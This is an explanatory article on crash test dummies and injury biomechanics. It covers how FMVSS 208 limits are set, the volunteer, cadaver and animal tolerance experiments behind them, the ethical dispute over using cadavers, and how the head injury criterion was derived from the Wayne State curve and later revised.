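# Injury biomechanics and crash test dummies as the measurement base of vehicle safety regulation

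## What does a crash test measure, and why does it need a dummy?

A crash test dummy, called an anthropomorphic test device (ATD) in official texts, is a human-shaped device with sensors inside it. Engineers seat it in a car, run the car into a barrier, and use the sensors to measure how hard the crash pushed, bent and squeezed each part of the body. Governments have based laws on these measurements. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes and enforces the safety standards for new vehicles. Its frontal crash standard, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (FMVSS 208), aims to reduce deaths and injuries through requirements "in terms of forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies in test crashes".

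Regulators want to reduce deaths and injuries, but a crash test can record only forces, accelerations and deflections (how far a part gives way), because nobody may put a living person in the car. Injury biomechanics, the study of how mechanical loads damage the body, connects these measurements to deaths and injuries.

### The second collision

A frontal crash involves two impacts. First the car strikes something and stops. The people inside are still moving at the car's old speed, and a moment later they strike the steering wheel, the dashboard or the windscreen. This "second collision" does most of the harm that car design can prevent. The Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a ruling on the carmakers' challenge to an early version of FMVSS 208, describes it. The judges noted that a regulator can try to prevent accidents or to prevent injuries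 once an accident happens, and that FMVSS 208 aims to do the second. Padding and collapsible steering columns help, they explained, but preventing the worst injuries calls for a restraint that absorbs the deceleration and keeps the occupant from hitting the interior.

At a given speed, the deceleration a person undergoes in a crash depends on stopping distance. In June 2003 a laboratory ran a 2002 Saturn Vue into a flat rigid barrier at 47.9 km/h, and the test report held by NHTSA gives the vehicle's crush as 515 millimetres. If the car stopped in about that distance, its average deceleration was v²/2d, where v is the impact speed and d the stopping distance, or roughly 17 times the acceleration of gravity (17 g). An unbelted driver keeps moving at nearly 48 km/h while the car stops. If his head then hits something hard and stops within five centimetres, the same formula gives about 180 g.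 A belt and an air bag protect him by increasing his stopping distance.

An accelerometer bolted to the car floor is therefore not enough, because it records only the first collision. No sensor on the car body could have detected the differences between the driver and passenger dummies in another barrier test reported by NHTSA. The driver dummy's chest underwent 63.8 g, and its breastbone moved 65 millimetres towards the spine. The passenger dummy's chest underwent 48.2 g and only 24 millimetres of compression. But its head injury criterion (HIC), a number computed from the head's acceleration and how long it lasts, was 2,826, about four times what FMVSS 208 now allows.

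### From injury to a legal limit

To regulate injuries such as broken ribs through crash tests, regulators need a scale for grading injuries, experiments that relate the grades to a mechanical quantity, a formula for that quantity, a dummy that reproduces it, and a numerical limit. They then need figures from real roads to find out whether people are safer.

The usual injury scale is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which dates from 1969 and belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). According to AAAM's *General AIS FAQs*, the code records an injury's type, location and severity, with severity graded from 1 to 6. A Springer reference table, *Abbreviated Injury Scale*, names the six grades minor, moderate, serious, severe, critical and unsurvivable; researchers write "AIS 3+" for injuries that are serious or worse. AAAM reserves grade 6 for particular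 injuries, so a patient does not receive it simply for having died. *Injury Severity Scoring*, a guide for hospital surgeons, notes that the grades rank threat to life and are not a comprehensive measure of severity. A shattered ankle that ends somebody's working life may therefore rank below a chest injury that heals in a few months, and any measure built on the scale has the same limitation.

*Development of Improved Injury Criteria for the Assessment of Advanced Automotive Restraint* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999) starts from the engineering principle that what happens inside a structure depends only on its shape, its materials, and the forces and motions at its surface. If that is true of a body, researchers can apply forces to a stand-in for a living person, record the forces and the injuries, and search statistically for the quantity that best predicts them. The stand-ins are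 cadavers, animals, and volunteers tested at levels too low to injure them. The result is an injury criterion, a formula that turns measured forces, accelerations or deflections into one number. Where the data allow, researchers also derive an injury risk function, a curve giving the probability of an injury of stated severity at each value of the criterion.

Crash tests use dummies instead of cadavers partly because cadaver results vary too much. Eppinger and colleagues list age, sex, body dimensions, mass and tissue decay after death among the causes. The 1966 statute behind the American standards requires them to be "stated in objective terms", and a carmaker who fails a test will want to know that the result was due to the car and not the particular body in it. A dummy can give nearly the same reading a week later or in another laboratory. But a dummy does not bleed or suffer concussion,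 so every statement about harm has to be inferred from its sensor readings, using the earlier experiments.

Some cars have seat sensors that detect people but not dummies, so the air bag would stay off in a test. FMVSS 208 requires the makers of these cars to give NHTSA a way to bypass the sensor, so that the restraints work as they would with people in the seats. The standard's procedures also use real people, including children, but only to check, without a crash, that an air bag switches itself off or on for the right occupant.

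A criterion becomes law when a regulator attaches a performance limit to it, the highest value that a car may produce in the test. Biomechanical evidence helps regulators choose the limit but does not determine it. Eppinger and colleagues, most of whom worked for the regulator, write that a statistically adequate number of tests would cost too much, so eventually somebody has to pool the evidence and "apply a judgement" about what tolerance level is reasonable for a given risk. Such judgements can change. FMVSS 208 limits compression of the same dummy's chest to 76 millimetres for cars certified under the older requirements and 63 millimetres for those certified under the later ones.

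Researchers need field data to learn whether any of this protects people. In its advanced air bag rule, NHTSA (2000) compared how often front-seat occupants died in vehicles with and without air bags, and from this estimated how many lives air bags had saved. Most of the lives saved were in crashes where the vehicle's speed changed by more than 20 miles an hour (32 km/h). No laboratory can produce this kind of evidence, but it arrives years after the cars are on the road, and analysts have to separate the effect of the air bag from everything else that differs between newer and older cars.

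### Whose body?

Because people vary in size and each dummy has a fixed size, engineers choose dummy sizes by percentile. A 50th percentile man is larger than half of adult men, a 5th percentile woman is larger than only 5 percent of adult women, and a 95th percentile man is larger than 95 percent of adult men. The small female dummy used in frontal tests weighs 49 kilograms, according to a paper by Summers on NHTSA's research, and is about 1.5 metres tall. The mid-size male is about 175 centimetres tall and weighs about 77 kilograms, and the large male is about 188 centimetres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms.

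Percentiles describe only body size. US regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, define the 5th percentile adult female as a person with certain dimensions and weight. The definition does not include bone strength, age or pelvis shape.

According to NHTSA, the crash tests in FMVSS 208 used only one size of dummy, the mid-size man, until the advanced air bag rule. The rule introduced what NHTSA called "an entire family of test dummies" by adding a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old, but it did not add a large man. The standard requires a driver's seat belt to adjust to fit everyone from the 5th percentile woman to the 95th percentile man, but none of its crash tests measures how well the belt holds a man at the top of that range.

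Dummies also differ by the direction of impact they are designed for. Hybrid III, which General Motors introduced in 1976, is the frontal dummy of FMVSS 208. THOR is a newer frontal dummy with more sensors and a more human-like spine and pelvis. WorldSID is a side-impact dummy developed internationally to replace several competing designs. The American side-impact standard uses other models. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a notice on its 2007 side-impact rule, names the ES-2re for mid-size men and the SID-IIs for smaller adults.

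### One barrier test

The frontal barrier test is the simplest to follow from start to finish. Most of the details below come from the Code of Federal Regulations and from NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 208, Occupant Crash Protection* (2008), the instructions for the laboratories that NHTSA hires.

Technicians prepare the dummy carefully before a crash test because one that sits a little further forward meets the air bag at a different moment, which changes the readings. The dummy first spends 16 hours in air between 69 and 72 °F (about 21 to 22 °C). It wears a close-fitting cotton shirt, short trousers and size 11 shoes. Technicians tighten each limb joint until it just holds the limb's weight when extended. For the mid-size male, they put the seat midway along its track, centre the steering wheel, and lower the dummy until its hip point is within half an inch of a prescribed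 spot and its head is level to within half a degree. The right foot rests on the accelerator. The hands go on the rim of the wheel, with the thumbs under tape that releases at a push of two to five pounds. After fastening the belt, the technicians take the slack out of the lap portion, then pull the shoulder strap out and let it retract four times.

The dummy contains three accelerometers in the head, three in the chest, a gauge that measures how far the breastbone moves towards the spine, one load cell at the top of the neck, and one in each thigh.

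A cable then tows the car down a straight road at least 500 feet (150 metres) long. The car accelerates over the first 100 feet, at no more than half a g to avoid disturbing the dummies. The dummies settle over the next 100 feet, and the car's speed steadies over the rest; it must come within 0.8 km/h of the target. The cable releases just before the end, and the car rolls freely into a block of reinforced concrete six feet thick, weighing about 100,000 pounds (45 tonnes), with a sheet of plywood on its face. Only the next 300 milliseconds count legally, which at the minimum rate of 10,000 samples a second gives 3,000 readings from each sensor.

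Analysts filter the signals, compute the criteria and compare them with the limits. The following limits apply to the two adult dummies in cars covered by the newer requirements.

| Reading | Mid-size male (50th percentile) | Small female (5th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Head injury criterion, over at most 15 ms (HIC15) | 700 | 700 |
| Combined neck load (Nij) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Neck tension | 4,170 N | 2,620 N |
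| Neck compression | 4,000 N | 2,520 N |
| Chest acceleration, ignoring peaks totalling up to 3 ms | 60 g | 60 g |
| Chest compression | 63 mm | 52 mm |
| Force along each thigh | 10,000 N | 6,805 N |

The combined neck load is a good example of how a criterion works. Its formula is

Nij = F/F_c + M/M_c

where F is the force along the neck, M is the bending moment where the skull meets the spine, and F_c and M_c are critical values that depend on the dummy and on the direction of loading. Suppose that a crash stretches the neck with 2,000 newtons while bending it backwards with 50 newton-metres. For the mid-size male the critical values are 6,806 newtons and 135 newton-metres, so Nij is 0.29 + 0.37 = 0.66, a pass. For the small female they are 4,287 and 67, and the same loads give 0.47 + 0.75 = 1.21, a failure, although the tension alone is within her limit.

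The car must meet every limit in the table, so a good chest reading cannot make up for a bad head reading. The dummy must also stay within the passenger compartment. The frontal standard sets no limits for the abdomen, the arms or the lower legs, so readings from those regions cannot cause a car to fail.

For most current cars, the requirement for belted dummies applies at any speed up to 56 km/h, and a separate test uses unbelted dummies at 32 to 40 km/h. A laboratory crashes a given car at only one speed, so NHTSA warns manufacturers that a car that passes the tests in its laboratory procedure does not necessarily comply with the standard.

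### Standards and ratings

FMVSS 208 is binding. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. In Europe and many other countries, the binding tests come from UN regulations, and a government authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it. Under either system, a car that doesn't meet the requirements may not lawfully go on sale.

Consumer ratings use much the same equipment as compliance tests, but for a different purpose. NHTSA runs the US New Car Assessment Program (US NCAP), Euro NCAP does similar work in Europe, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, publishes its own ratings. The test NHTSA commissioned to rate a 2015 BMW X5 looked much like a compliance test. The laboratory drove the car at 56.14 km/h into a barrier carrying 176 load cells, with a mid-size male Hybrid III dummy in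 the driver's seat, a small female dummy in the front passenger seat and 19 cameras running.

The US NCAP rating test used to be more severe than the test required by the federal standard, FMVSS 208. Before the advanced air bag rule, the standard's belted test was run at up to 48 km/h, while NCAP tested at 56 km/h, so the car had to absorb about 36 percent more energy. In September 2007, NHTSA began phasing in a 56 km/h belted test under the standard, which made the speed once used to rate cars part of the legal minimum.

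Safety standards and ratings still differ in how they treat the margin by which a car passes. The driver dummy in the Saturn Vue had an HIC15 of 279. Under the standard, that result counts the same as a 699 because both pass. A rating can give the maker credit for the difference, but its only sanction is the buyer's opinion. That sanction can be severe. In the late 1990s, Euro NCAP gave the Rover 100, a design some 18 years old, one star for protecting adults. Sales collapsed, and Rover soon stopped making it.

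## How did researchers find out how much force a human body can take?

The researchers whose experiments underlie crash test limits studied different degrees of harm. *Fundamentals of Impact Biomechanics* (King, 2000) describes levels of human "tolerance" ranging from the point at which a volunteer says "ouch" to the point at which half the subjects would die. Researchers could test living people only near the bottom of that range, so they studied more severe harm using cadavers, animals and the victims of real crashes. None of these responds exactly as a living motorist would, and the resulting estimates of tolerance are too high in some cases and too low in others.

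### Volunteers

John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, rode rocket sleds to find out whether pilots could survive ejecting from fast aircraft. He began at what is now Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to the New Mexico Museum of Space History's *John P. Stapp*, he made sixteen runs there between December 1947 and August 1948, at up to 35 g. But Bushnell, in *History of Research in Space Biology and Biodynamics*, an official Air Force history, puts Stapp's peak at Edwards at roughly 46 g. A co-worker took more than 38 g, which built up much faster. Both men showed signs of shock, but neither suffered permanent harm. These decelerations lasted less than half a second, and the sleds never went faster than about 250 km/h.

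Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico had a longer track and water brakes, which let Stapp go faster and decelerate for longer. In March 1954 he reached about 675 km/h and took up to 22 g. In August he reached about 810 km/h but took only 12 g, in a run meant mainly to expose him to the wind. On 10 December he reached about 1,030 km/h and stopped in 1.4 seconds. The deceleration stayed at 25 g or more for over a second, with peaks of 35 and 40 g. The straps bruised him and grains of sand raised blood blisters. He wrote that the pain in his eyes was rather like "the extraction of a molar without an anesthetic". He could see again after about eight and a half minutes, and he had two black eyes. PBS's *Spacemen gallery* gives 46.2 g for the December run, but that is close to Bushnell's figure for the earlier run at Edwards.

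Stapp's 40 g was more than twice the Saturn Vue's average of about 17 g in its barrier test, and his deceleration lasted far longer than the Vue's, which took roughly 0.08 seconds. But he rode in a tight harness with his arms and legs secured, and he hit nothing. On the December run, a helmet also covered his whole head. His runs are good evidence that a fit man can survive a violent stop if something holds him properly, which supports the case for seat belts, but they provide very little evidence about what happens to a head that strikes a dashboard.

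A few riders also could not establish a limit for everybody. In May 1958 another Air Force officer, Captain Beeding, experienced 83 g on a different Holloman track. According to *Multiple G*, a chapter of a NASA history, he suffered shock and minor injuries, and judged after this one run that 83 g was about as much as a human being could tolerate.

Lawrence Patrick, a professor at Wayne State University in Detroit, took similar risks for car safety. According to Jalopnik's *How Dead Bodies Save Lives Every Day On The Road*, he rode a deceleration sled more than 400 times and let a 22-pound (10 kg) metal pendulum hit him in the chest. His students volunteered for blows to the knee of up to 1,000 pounds of force, or about 4,450 newtons. FMVSS 208 now allows 10,000 newtons along the thigh of the mid-size male dummy, more than twice what the students took. Evidence for forces between those two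 levels had to come from test subjects that could be injured.

Patrick also worked on what became the most useful set of volunteer data. With Ewing, Thomas and others, he wrote *Dynamic Response of the Head and Neck of the Living Human* (1969), a joint Army and Navy report. The Naval Biodynamics Laboratory in New Orleans continued this work. Its staff strapped a volunteer's torso to an upright seat, left his head and neck free, and accelerated the sled so abruptly that his head whipped forward as it would in a frontal crash.

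Weiss and Lustick's *Guidelines for Safe Human Experimental Exposure to Impact Acceleration* describes the laboratory's precautions. Each man first moved his head as fast as he could in every direction so the staff could measure the motion his own muscles could produce. Most series began at 3 g, within that range, and in a new series the staff raised the peak by only 1 g at a time. The recommended ceiling for frontal runs was 15.6 g. For sideways runs, it was 11.3 g for a very short pulse and 7.2 g for a longer one.

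The laboratory reported no injuries at these levels, but it did not count minor complaints as injuries. Headaches were common and could be severe for up to a minute. One man had a sore neck for two weeks after a diagonal impact, and the laboratory removed him from the programme. Several men fainted, some before the sled had moved, and one man's heart stopped for eight or nine seconds while he waited for the impact. Weiss and Lustick attribute the fainting to the restraints and to psychological stress, because it was no more frequent in harder impacts.

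Experiments like these can show how a living head and neck move when the muscles are working, but they cannot show at what point a neck breaks. Weiss and Lustick write that researchers must infer this from substitutes or accident statistics. The movement data also have weaknesses. Eppinger and colleagues point out that researchers can attach instruments only to the outside of a volunteer and have trouble determining how much he tensed his muscles. Espelien, Donlon and colleagues, in *Test Method for Developing Updated Neck Biofidelity Corridors*, add that the naval data contain uncertainties about how the instruments were attached, tracked and timed.

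The subjects were also all men. Espelien and colleagues describe them as mid-size and of military age, and one set of measurements they reproduce comes from 13 subjects. Engineers still use these data to check the necks of dummies and computer models. To represent a small woman, they have usually scaled the men's results by ratios of length and mass. Nobody can check that scaling directly, because a modern laboratory would probably not get permission to expose female volunteers to the same impacts.

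### Cadavers

Researchers at Wayne State began testing cadavers in 1939, according to PRI's *Crash test cadavers save lives* (2014). In their early work, they dropped heads onto hard surfaces to find out what would fracture the skull. Jalopnik also describes a whole body falling down an empty lift shaft. The skull fractures became part of the evidence for the Wayne State tolerance curve, from which engineers later derived the head injury criterion.

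Charles Kroell and his colleagues studied how much force the chest could take, as Wayne State had done for the skull, but with better instruments and more bodies. General Motors sponsored the tests, which used cadavers from a willed-body programme at the University of California at San Diego and continued for nearly ten years. *Thoracic Injury Potential*, Viano's later General Motors analysis, describes the method. The researchers sat a cadaver upright, usually with nothing behind its back. Elastic cords launched a rigid striker, which then slid freely into the middle of the breastbone. The front of the striker was an unpadded wooden disc 15.2 centimetres across, with its edge rounded to keep it from cutting into the chest. Instruments usually measured the force on the chest and how far the striker pushed into it.

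Kroell, Schneider and Nahum (1971), in *Impact Tolerance and Response of the Human Thorax*, hit cadavers in the chest with strikers weighing from 3.6 to 52 pounds (1.6 to 24 kg) at speeds from 14 to 32 miles an hour (23 to 51 km/h), with the lightest strikers going fastest. In twelve of the cadavers, they pressurized the aorta with liquid before the blow to make up for the missing blood pressure. They then opened every chest and dissected the heart and the main vessels.

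Viano's analysis covers 52 tests. Most of the bodies were male. The average age at death was about 65, although the bodies included people aged 29 and 81. Rib fractures were the most common injury, with an average of 6.2 per body in one group of tests and 14 in another.

Kroell had expected injury to depend on how far the striker pushed the chest in, and the data supported this. Compression, measured as a share of the chest's depth, predicted injury better than force or acceleration. A light, fast striker can produce a high peak force without pushing the chest in very far, while a heavier, slower one can crush the chest with a lower peak force. Peak force predicted injury reasonably well only when researchers compared similar impacts.

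Viano concluded from the same tests that life-threatening injury becomes a realistic danger when the chest is compressed by more than 32 percent of its depth, or a little over seven centimetres in a chest 23 centimetres deep. He argued that beyond this point the rib cage seems to lose its stability and collapse, which breaks many ribs and exposes the organs and large vessels behind them.

The sample was large for this kind of work, but the researchers had spread it unevenly across eleven combinations of mass and speed, with one to eleven bodies in each. Pooling the results would have favoured the combinations with the most bodies, so Viano averaged the results within each combination. He admitted that this gave a single cadaver as much weight as a group of eleven. On his averages, compression no longer indicated how severe the injuries were once it neared 40 percent of chest depth, where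 the grades ranged from 3 to 6 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

He also objected to scoring rib and organ injuries together. Ribs break more often than organs rupture, so a combined score mostly reflects broken ribs, even though ruptured organs and vessels are more life-threatening.

Viano reports an earlier statistical analysis by Neathery, which found that an additional 25 years of age added about one grade of injury severity, so a blow that would cause a moderate injury at 40 would cause a serious one at 65. A limit taken directly from these cadavers therefore includes a margin of safety for a 40-year-old driver but none for an 85-year-old.

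### How the dead differ from the living

If cadavers are more fragile than living people, they should suffer more severe injuries in similar crashes. Patrick and Levine (1975), in *Injury to Unembalmed Belted Cadavers in Simulated Collisions*, put cadavers in three-point belts through simulated collisions at 20, 30 and 40 miles an hour (32, 48 and 64 km/h). The cadavers suffered the same types of injury that doctors had reported in living people, but the injuries were more severe at a given collision severity. Ribs began to break at 30 miles an hour. Abdominal injuries were especially common because the bodies slid forward under the lap belt. The test seat had no instrument panel to stop them, and a cadaver cannot brace its legs. Patrick and Levine concluded that cadavers were an excellent guide to the types of injury to expect, which is a more modest claim than saying they show how severe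 the injuries will be.

The naval sled runs allow a closer comparison because researchers at the University of Heidelberg later repeated the same arrangement with cadavers. According to Espelien and colleagues, neck injuries occurred in 9 of 13 runs at 11 to 15 g, a range that had not injured the naval volunteers. The difference is probably due partly to muscle and partly to age. Cadavers still tend to be old. The ten that Espelien and colleagues listed for new neck tests, seven women and three men, were aged 62 to 84. An autopsy can also find a small ligament tear that a doctor examining a living volunteer might miss. Because the comparison cannot separate these explanations, it gives no reliable factor for adjusting cadaver neck results to apply to living people.

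Cadaver tests can make an impact look less harmful to the brain than it is. In *Impact Head Injury* (AGARD, 1997), the proceedings of a NATO research meeting, Kallieris and colleagues compared cadaver tests with autopsies of people killed in accidents. The researchers struck the cadavers' heads at 20 km/h. The patterns of injury were similar, but the accident victims had worse bleeding on the surface of the brain. The accidents may have been more violent. Another possible reason is that the researchers had not managed to refill the cadavers' smallest blood vessels, which cannot bleed when empty. In the same tests, padding prevented skull fractures but not brain injuries, so examining only the skull would have made the padding seem more protective than it was.

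No way of preparing a cadaver restores brain function, so researchers can study loss of consciousness, swelling in the hours after an injury and the slow death of damaged nerve fibres only in living subjects.

### Animals

The main advantage of animals, according to Eppinger and colleagues, is that their blood is circulating and their tissues are alive when the injury happens. Researchers can also expose them to impacts that no volunteer could accept. At Edwards, Stapp exposed chimpanzees to sustained decelerations of 65 g and peaks of about 150 g without finding the level that would kill them. Chimpanzees also rode the sled at Holloman before he did. The deaths there came from the equipment, an experimental windshield built to blow off during the run, which injured several chimpanzees and killed more than one.

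By the 1990s researchers were using animals mainly to study damage they could not see in cadavers. One group that reported at the NATO meeting had abruptly rotated the heads of miniature pigs and found injured nerve fibres throughout the brain. The pattern of damage matched the loading well, and the group could estimate injury thresholds, but it had too few animals to establish how severity increased with the load. Another group stretched the optic nerves of guinea pigs by measured amounts to find out how much stretching damages the fibres.

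Researchers then have to convert each animal result to human size. When a head rotates suddenly, the skull drags the brain round with it, and the strain inside grows roughly with the square of the brain's width. If an animal's brain were half as wide as a human's and otherwise identical, it would need about four times the rotational acceleration to suffer the same strain, so a threshold measured in the animal would have to be divided by about four. But a pig's brain also has a different shape from a human's and sits differently on the spinal cord. Eppinger and colleagues warn that scaled values become less accurate as the two bodies become less like scale models of each other. King thought that better head injury criteria would require more animal research, and he expected ethical objections, among other things, to limit it.

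### Reconstructed crashes

Road crashes injure living people of both sexes and all ages, and cause the injuries that regulators want to prevent. But nobody was measuring the forces on these people, so researchers have to work backwards from the damaged car, the scene and the medical record. Eppinger and colleagues note that forces and accelerations calculated this way are only estimates.

At the NATO meeting, a team from Wayne State, General Motors and a medical examiner's office reported one such reconstruction of a side impact that had caused fatal brain injuries. The team simulated the crash with a computer model of the head and found high shear stress in a region of the brain where the autopsy had found torn nerve fibres, which gives some support to the model. The reconstruction also suggested that the victim's head might have hit the bonnet of the other car, although the autopsy had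 found no sign of this. The autopsy may have missed a real contact, or the team may have estimated the head's motion wrongly, and one case is not enough to tell which.

Motor racing partly solved the measurement problem. Researchers fitted Indy cars with recorders that stored the car's deceleration in a crash. They then knew how severe each impact had been, and they could examine the driver, who had usually survived. Serious head and neck injuries were uncommon, yet when the researchers simulated such crashes on a sled, the dummies' highest loads were in the head and neck. Either the loads were higher in the dummies than in the drivers, or the drivers could withstand more than expected. Researchers could not tell which from the recordings, because the recorders measured the car and not the driver's neck. Racing drivers are also a poor sample of motorists.

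### The dispute over using cadavers

Crash researchers defend the use of cadavers mainly by pointing to the results. One of them, Lopez-Valdes, told PRI about a new seat belt that had performed extremely well with dummies. When his laboratory repeated the tests with cadavers, the belt protected the chest but not the pelvis. The dummies had no working parts in the pelvis that could reveal the flaw. The manufacturer corrected it before selling the belt.

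King estimated that each cadaver used to develop and validate safety improvements saved more than 60 lives. No register of cadavers existed, so King worked out how many had been used from 30 years of published research. If laboratories also used bodies in tests that they never published, the true ratio is lower. The estimate also depends on a larger assumption, that engineers would not have produced equally good belts, air bags and padding without cadavers. Volunteers, animals and accident statistics contributed too, so the estimate is a fair reason to think that the benefit was large, but it does not measure what cadavers alone achieved.

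Even a very large benefit would not show that the dead had agreed to take part. The San Diego bodies came from people who had willed them to research, but someone who leaves a body "to science" may be thinking of a dissecting room, not a crash sled. Many donors would not have known about crash research, which is the premise of a joke by the writer Mary Roach, quoted in Jalopnik, that pities anyone who made such a gift near Wayne State in the mid-1960s.

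Bach (2016), in *Still human*, argues that cadaver research in the United States is a large industry with little ethical or regulatory oversight, and that it should count as human subjects research. Federal rules on such research protect only living people, so Bach's proposal would be a substantial change.

Some crash laboratories already accept part of it. Espelien and colleagues, whose work NHTSA funded, obtained and treated their cadavers under the ethical guidelines in the agency's Order 700-5, and a review board at the University of Virginia approved their procedures. In *The ethics, applications, and contributions of cadaver testing in injury prevention research* (2024), Lopez-Valdes, Mascareñas Brito and colleagues call for common guidelines for the whole field, based on principles that already apply to research on human tissue and living subjects. These researchers and Bach largely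 agree that cadaver tests need ethical review, but it is still disputed whether the field can set its own rules or needs an outside authority to enforce them.

Suitable bodies are also scarce. Along with his estimate, King proposed that institutions with more cadavers than they need should send some each year to the few laboratories that do crash tests. That would give researchers larger samples, which they plainly needed for the chest data. But unless the consent form had mentioned it, some people's bodies would go to a laboratory they had never heard of, for a use they might not have imagined.

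## How was the head injury criterion derived, and what does it leave out?

FMVSS 208 limits the head injury criterion (HIC) to 700 for adult dummies. That limit goes back to a curve that a group at Wayne State University published in 1960, not to measurements of injured people. Other engineers turned the curve into a formula, which regulators later adjusted.

### The Wayne State curve

The Wayne State tolerance curve shows the average acceleration a head can undergo for a given time before concussion becomes likely. It slopes downwards because a head can withstand higher acceleration in a shorter impact. SAE International's *Human Tolerance to Impact Conditions as Related to Motor Vehicle Design* (2011), a survey of data gathered up to 1981, explains that each part of the curve came from a different kind of experiment.

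For impacts lasting 1 to 6 milliseconds, the group used the accelerations that had fractured skulls in its cadaver drops. A cadaver cannot suffer concussion, but Gurdjian, one of the researchers, had noticed that patients with a linear fracture (a crack that leaves the bone on both sides in line) had usually been unconscious or mildly concussed. The group therefore assumed that the acceleration needed to fracture a cadaver's skull was about the same as that needed to concuss a living person.

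For the part of the curve covering 6 to 10 milliseconds, researchers blew pulses of air onto the membrane covering animals' brains to find which pressures caused concussion. As with acceleration, the animals could withstand higher pressures for shorter times, according to the review *Towards clinical management of traumatic brain injury*. The researchers then compared these pressures with those inside cadaver heads during drop tests, and used the accelerations from the drops as points on the curve.

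For longer impacts, the curve was based on Stapp's sled runs and flattened out at 42 g. Patrick and his colleagues thought this was too low because other volunteers had survived simulated frontal crashes at more than 45 g. They recommended 80 g for padded impacts, and this became the accepted value. The volunteers' survival is a good reason to reject 42 g, but it does not show that 80 g is safe.

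The Wayne State group used very few bodies in its 1960 work, according to a history by the biomechanics researcher Narayan Yoganandan, reproduced in *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards* (Fenner, Thomas and colleagues, 2005). Besides isolated heads, the group used four whole embalmed cadavers, aged 63 to 76, and dropped them 23 times in all onto a steel block at 11 to 15 miles an hour (18 to 24 km/h). King, who worked at Wayne State, calls the instruments questionable but adds that a Japanese group led by Ono later confirmed the curve in experiments on primates. Ono's group used a much larger sample of 63 monkeys and 15 human skulls, although a monkey's brain is far smaller than a person's.

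The use of fractures to represent concussion is harder to defend, and two official accounts of it contradict each other. According to SAE International, concussion accompanies 80 percent of linear skull fractures, but the vast majority of concussions occur without a fracture. Eppinger and colleagues write instead that 80 percent of concussion patients also had linear fractures, which would make the force that cracks a skull a reasonable estimate of the force at which concussion begins. SAE International's version fits later evidence from American football better, since players often suffer concussion without breaking their skulls. If that version is right, many people suffer concussion at forces well below those that crack a skull, and a curve drawn through fractures is too high.

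### Gadd's severity index

The curve applies to a single average acceleration over a known time, but the acceleration in a real impact rises, falls and may rise again. Charles Gadd of General Motors devised a way to score such a pulse. If both axes of the Wayne State curve are logarithmic, the part between about 2.5 and 50 milliseconds is close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot represents a power law, and its slope gives

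a^2.5 × T = constant

where a is acceleration in multiples of g and T is the duration in seconds. Doubling the acceleration therefore cuts the tolerable time by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Gadd applied the same weighting to each instant of an uneven pulse and added up the results:

Severity index = ∫ a(t)^2.5 dt

This index gives extra weight to high accelerations, so one millisecond at 100 g adds as much to it as 56 milliseconds at 20 g. In *Use of a Weighted-Impulse Criterion for Estimating Injury Hazard*, Gadd (1966) argued that without this weighting, laboratory tests could rank designs in the wrong order, because different car parts produce acceleration pulses of very different shapes.

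Gadd proposed a severity index of 1,000 as the threshold of concussion in frontal impacts, and early versions of FMVSS 208 adopted it. But *Testing the Validity and Limitations of the Severity Index* (1970) describes the same value as the point of "danger to life", a much more serious outcome. In that study, nine cadavers sustained linear skull fractures at index values from 540 to 1,760, with a median of 910, so at least five of the nine skulls broke in impacts within the limit.

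Gadd later suggested a limit of 1,500 for blows without concentrated contact. He cited a rocket sled run in which Stapp's head reached an estimated 1,500, and Stapp suffered bleeding in the retina but no brain injury.

### Versace's criticism and the HIC

John Versace of Ford criticized the derivation in *A Review of the Severity Index* (1971). He argued that the same logic would support a wide range of exponents, including infinity, because Gadd had not separated the tolerance data from the question of how to grade severity. A tolerance curve identifies impacts that are equally harmful, but it does not show how much worse a harder impact is. If a^2.5 × T has the same value all along the curve, so does its square, a^5 × T², and the data fit both equally well.

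Versace also wanted a formula closer to the tolerance data. The Wayne State researchers had plotted average acceleration, whereas Gadd raised the acceleration at each instant to the power 2.5 before adding. Versace's version takes the average first, raises it to the power 2.5 and multiplies by the duration. NHTSA then changed this into the HIC:

HIC = maximum over t₁ and t₂ of { [ (1/(t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 × (t₂ − t₁) }

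The integral runs from t₁ to t₂, and a(t) is the total linear acceleration at the head's centre of gravity, combining readings from all three directions. A computer tries every pair of start and end times and keeps the highest result.

The search prevents a long, mild part of a pulse from masking a short, violent one. Suppose a head undergoes 150 g for 5 milliseconds and then 30 g for another 15. The average over the 20 milliseconds is 60 g, which gives a value of 558 under Versace's formula. The first 5 milliseconds alone give 1,378, and this is the HIC. James Newman, an engineer who spoke at the helmet workshop, objected that the method finds an "unsafe" pulse inside a "safe" one. In this example the method seems sensible, since the gentler deceleration afterwards cannot undo the damage from the first 5 milliseconds.

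The exponent also makes HIC values easy to misread. If two pulses have the same shape, head acceleration is only 32 percent higher at an HIC of 700 than at 350, not twice as high. The Saturn Vue's driver dummy, with an HIC15 of 279, would have reached the limit if every acceleration had been about 44 percent higher.

Versace thought researchers should eventually replace such formulas with a measure of the probable degree of brain injury. NHTSA instead kept HIC, with a limit of 1,000, and later disputes were mostly about the maximum length of the time interval used to calculate it.

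### How long should the interval be?

At first, the HIC calculation had no maximum time interval, which made long, moderate decelerations look extremely dangerous. Stapp's second at 25 g or more, for example, gives an HIC of over 3,000 if his head slowed with the sled. With a maximum interval of 36 milliseconds, even a constant 40 g would have given him only 364.

NHTSA considered the problem in 1986. The agency accepted from volunteer tests that long impacts carried a low risk of injury, but did not want to change the proportion of cars that passed. In its own set of test results, a 17-millisecond maximum would have cut the failure rate from 46 to 35 percent. NHTSA refused to shorten the interval that much without also lowering the limit, and proposed 36 milliseconds instead. At that length, a constant acceleration of 60 g gives

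60^2.5 × 0.036 ≈ 1,004

so the rule allowed the head an average of almost exactly 60 g in a long impact. The 36 milliseconds were therefore a compromise between the volunteer evidence and the agency's wish to keep the test about as hard to pass as before.

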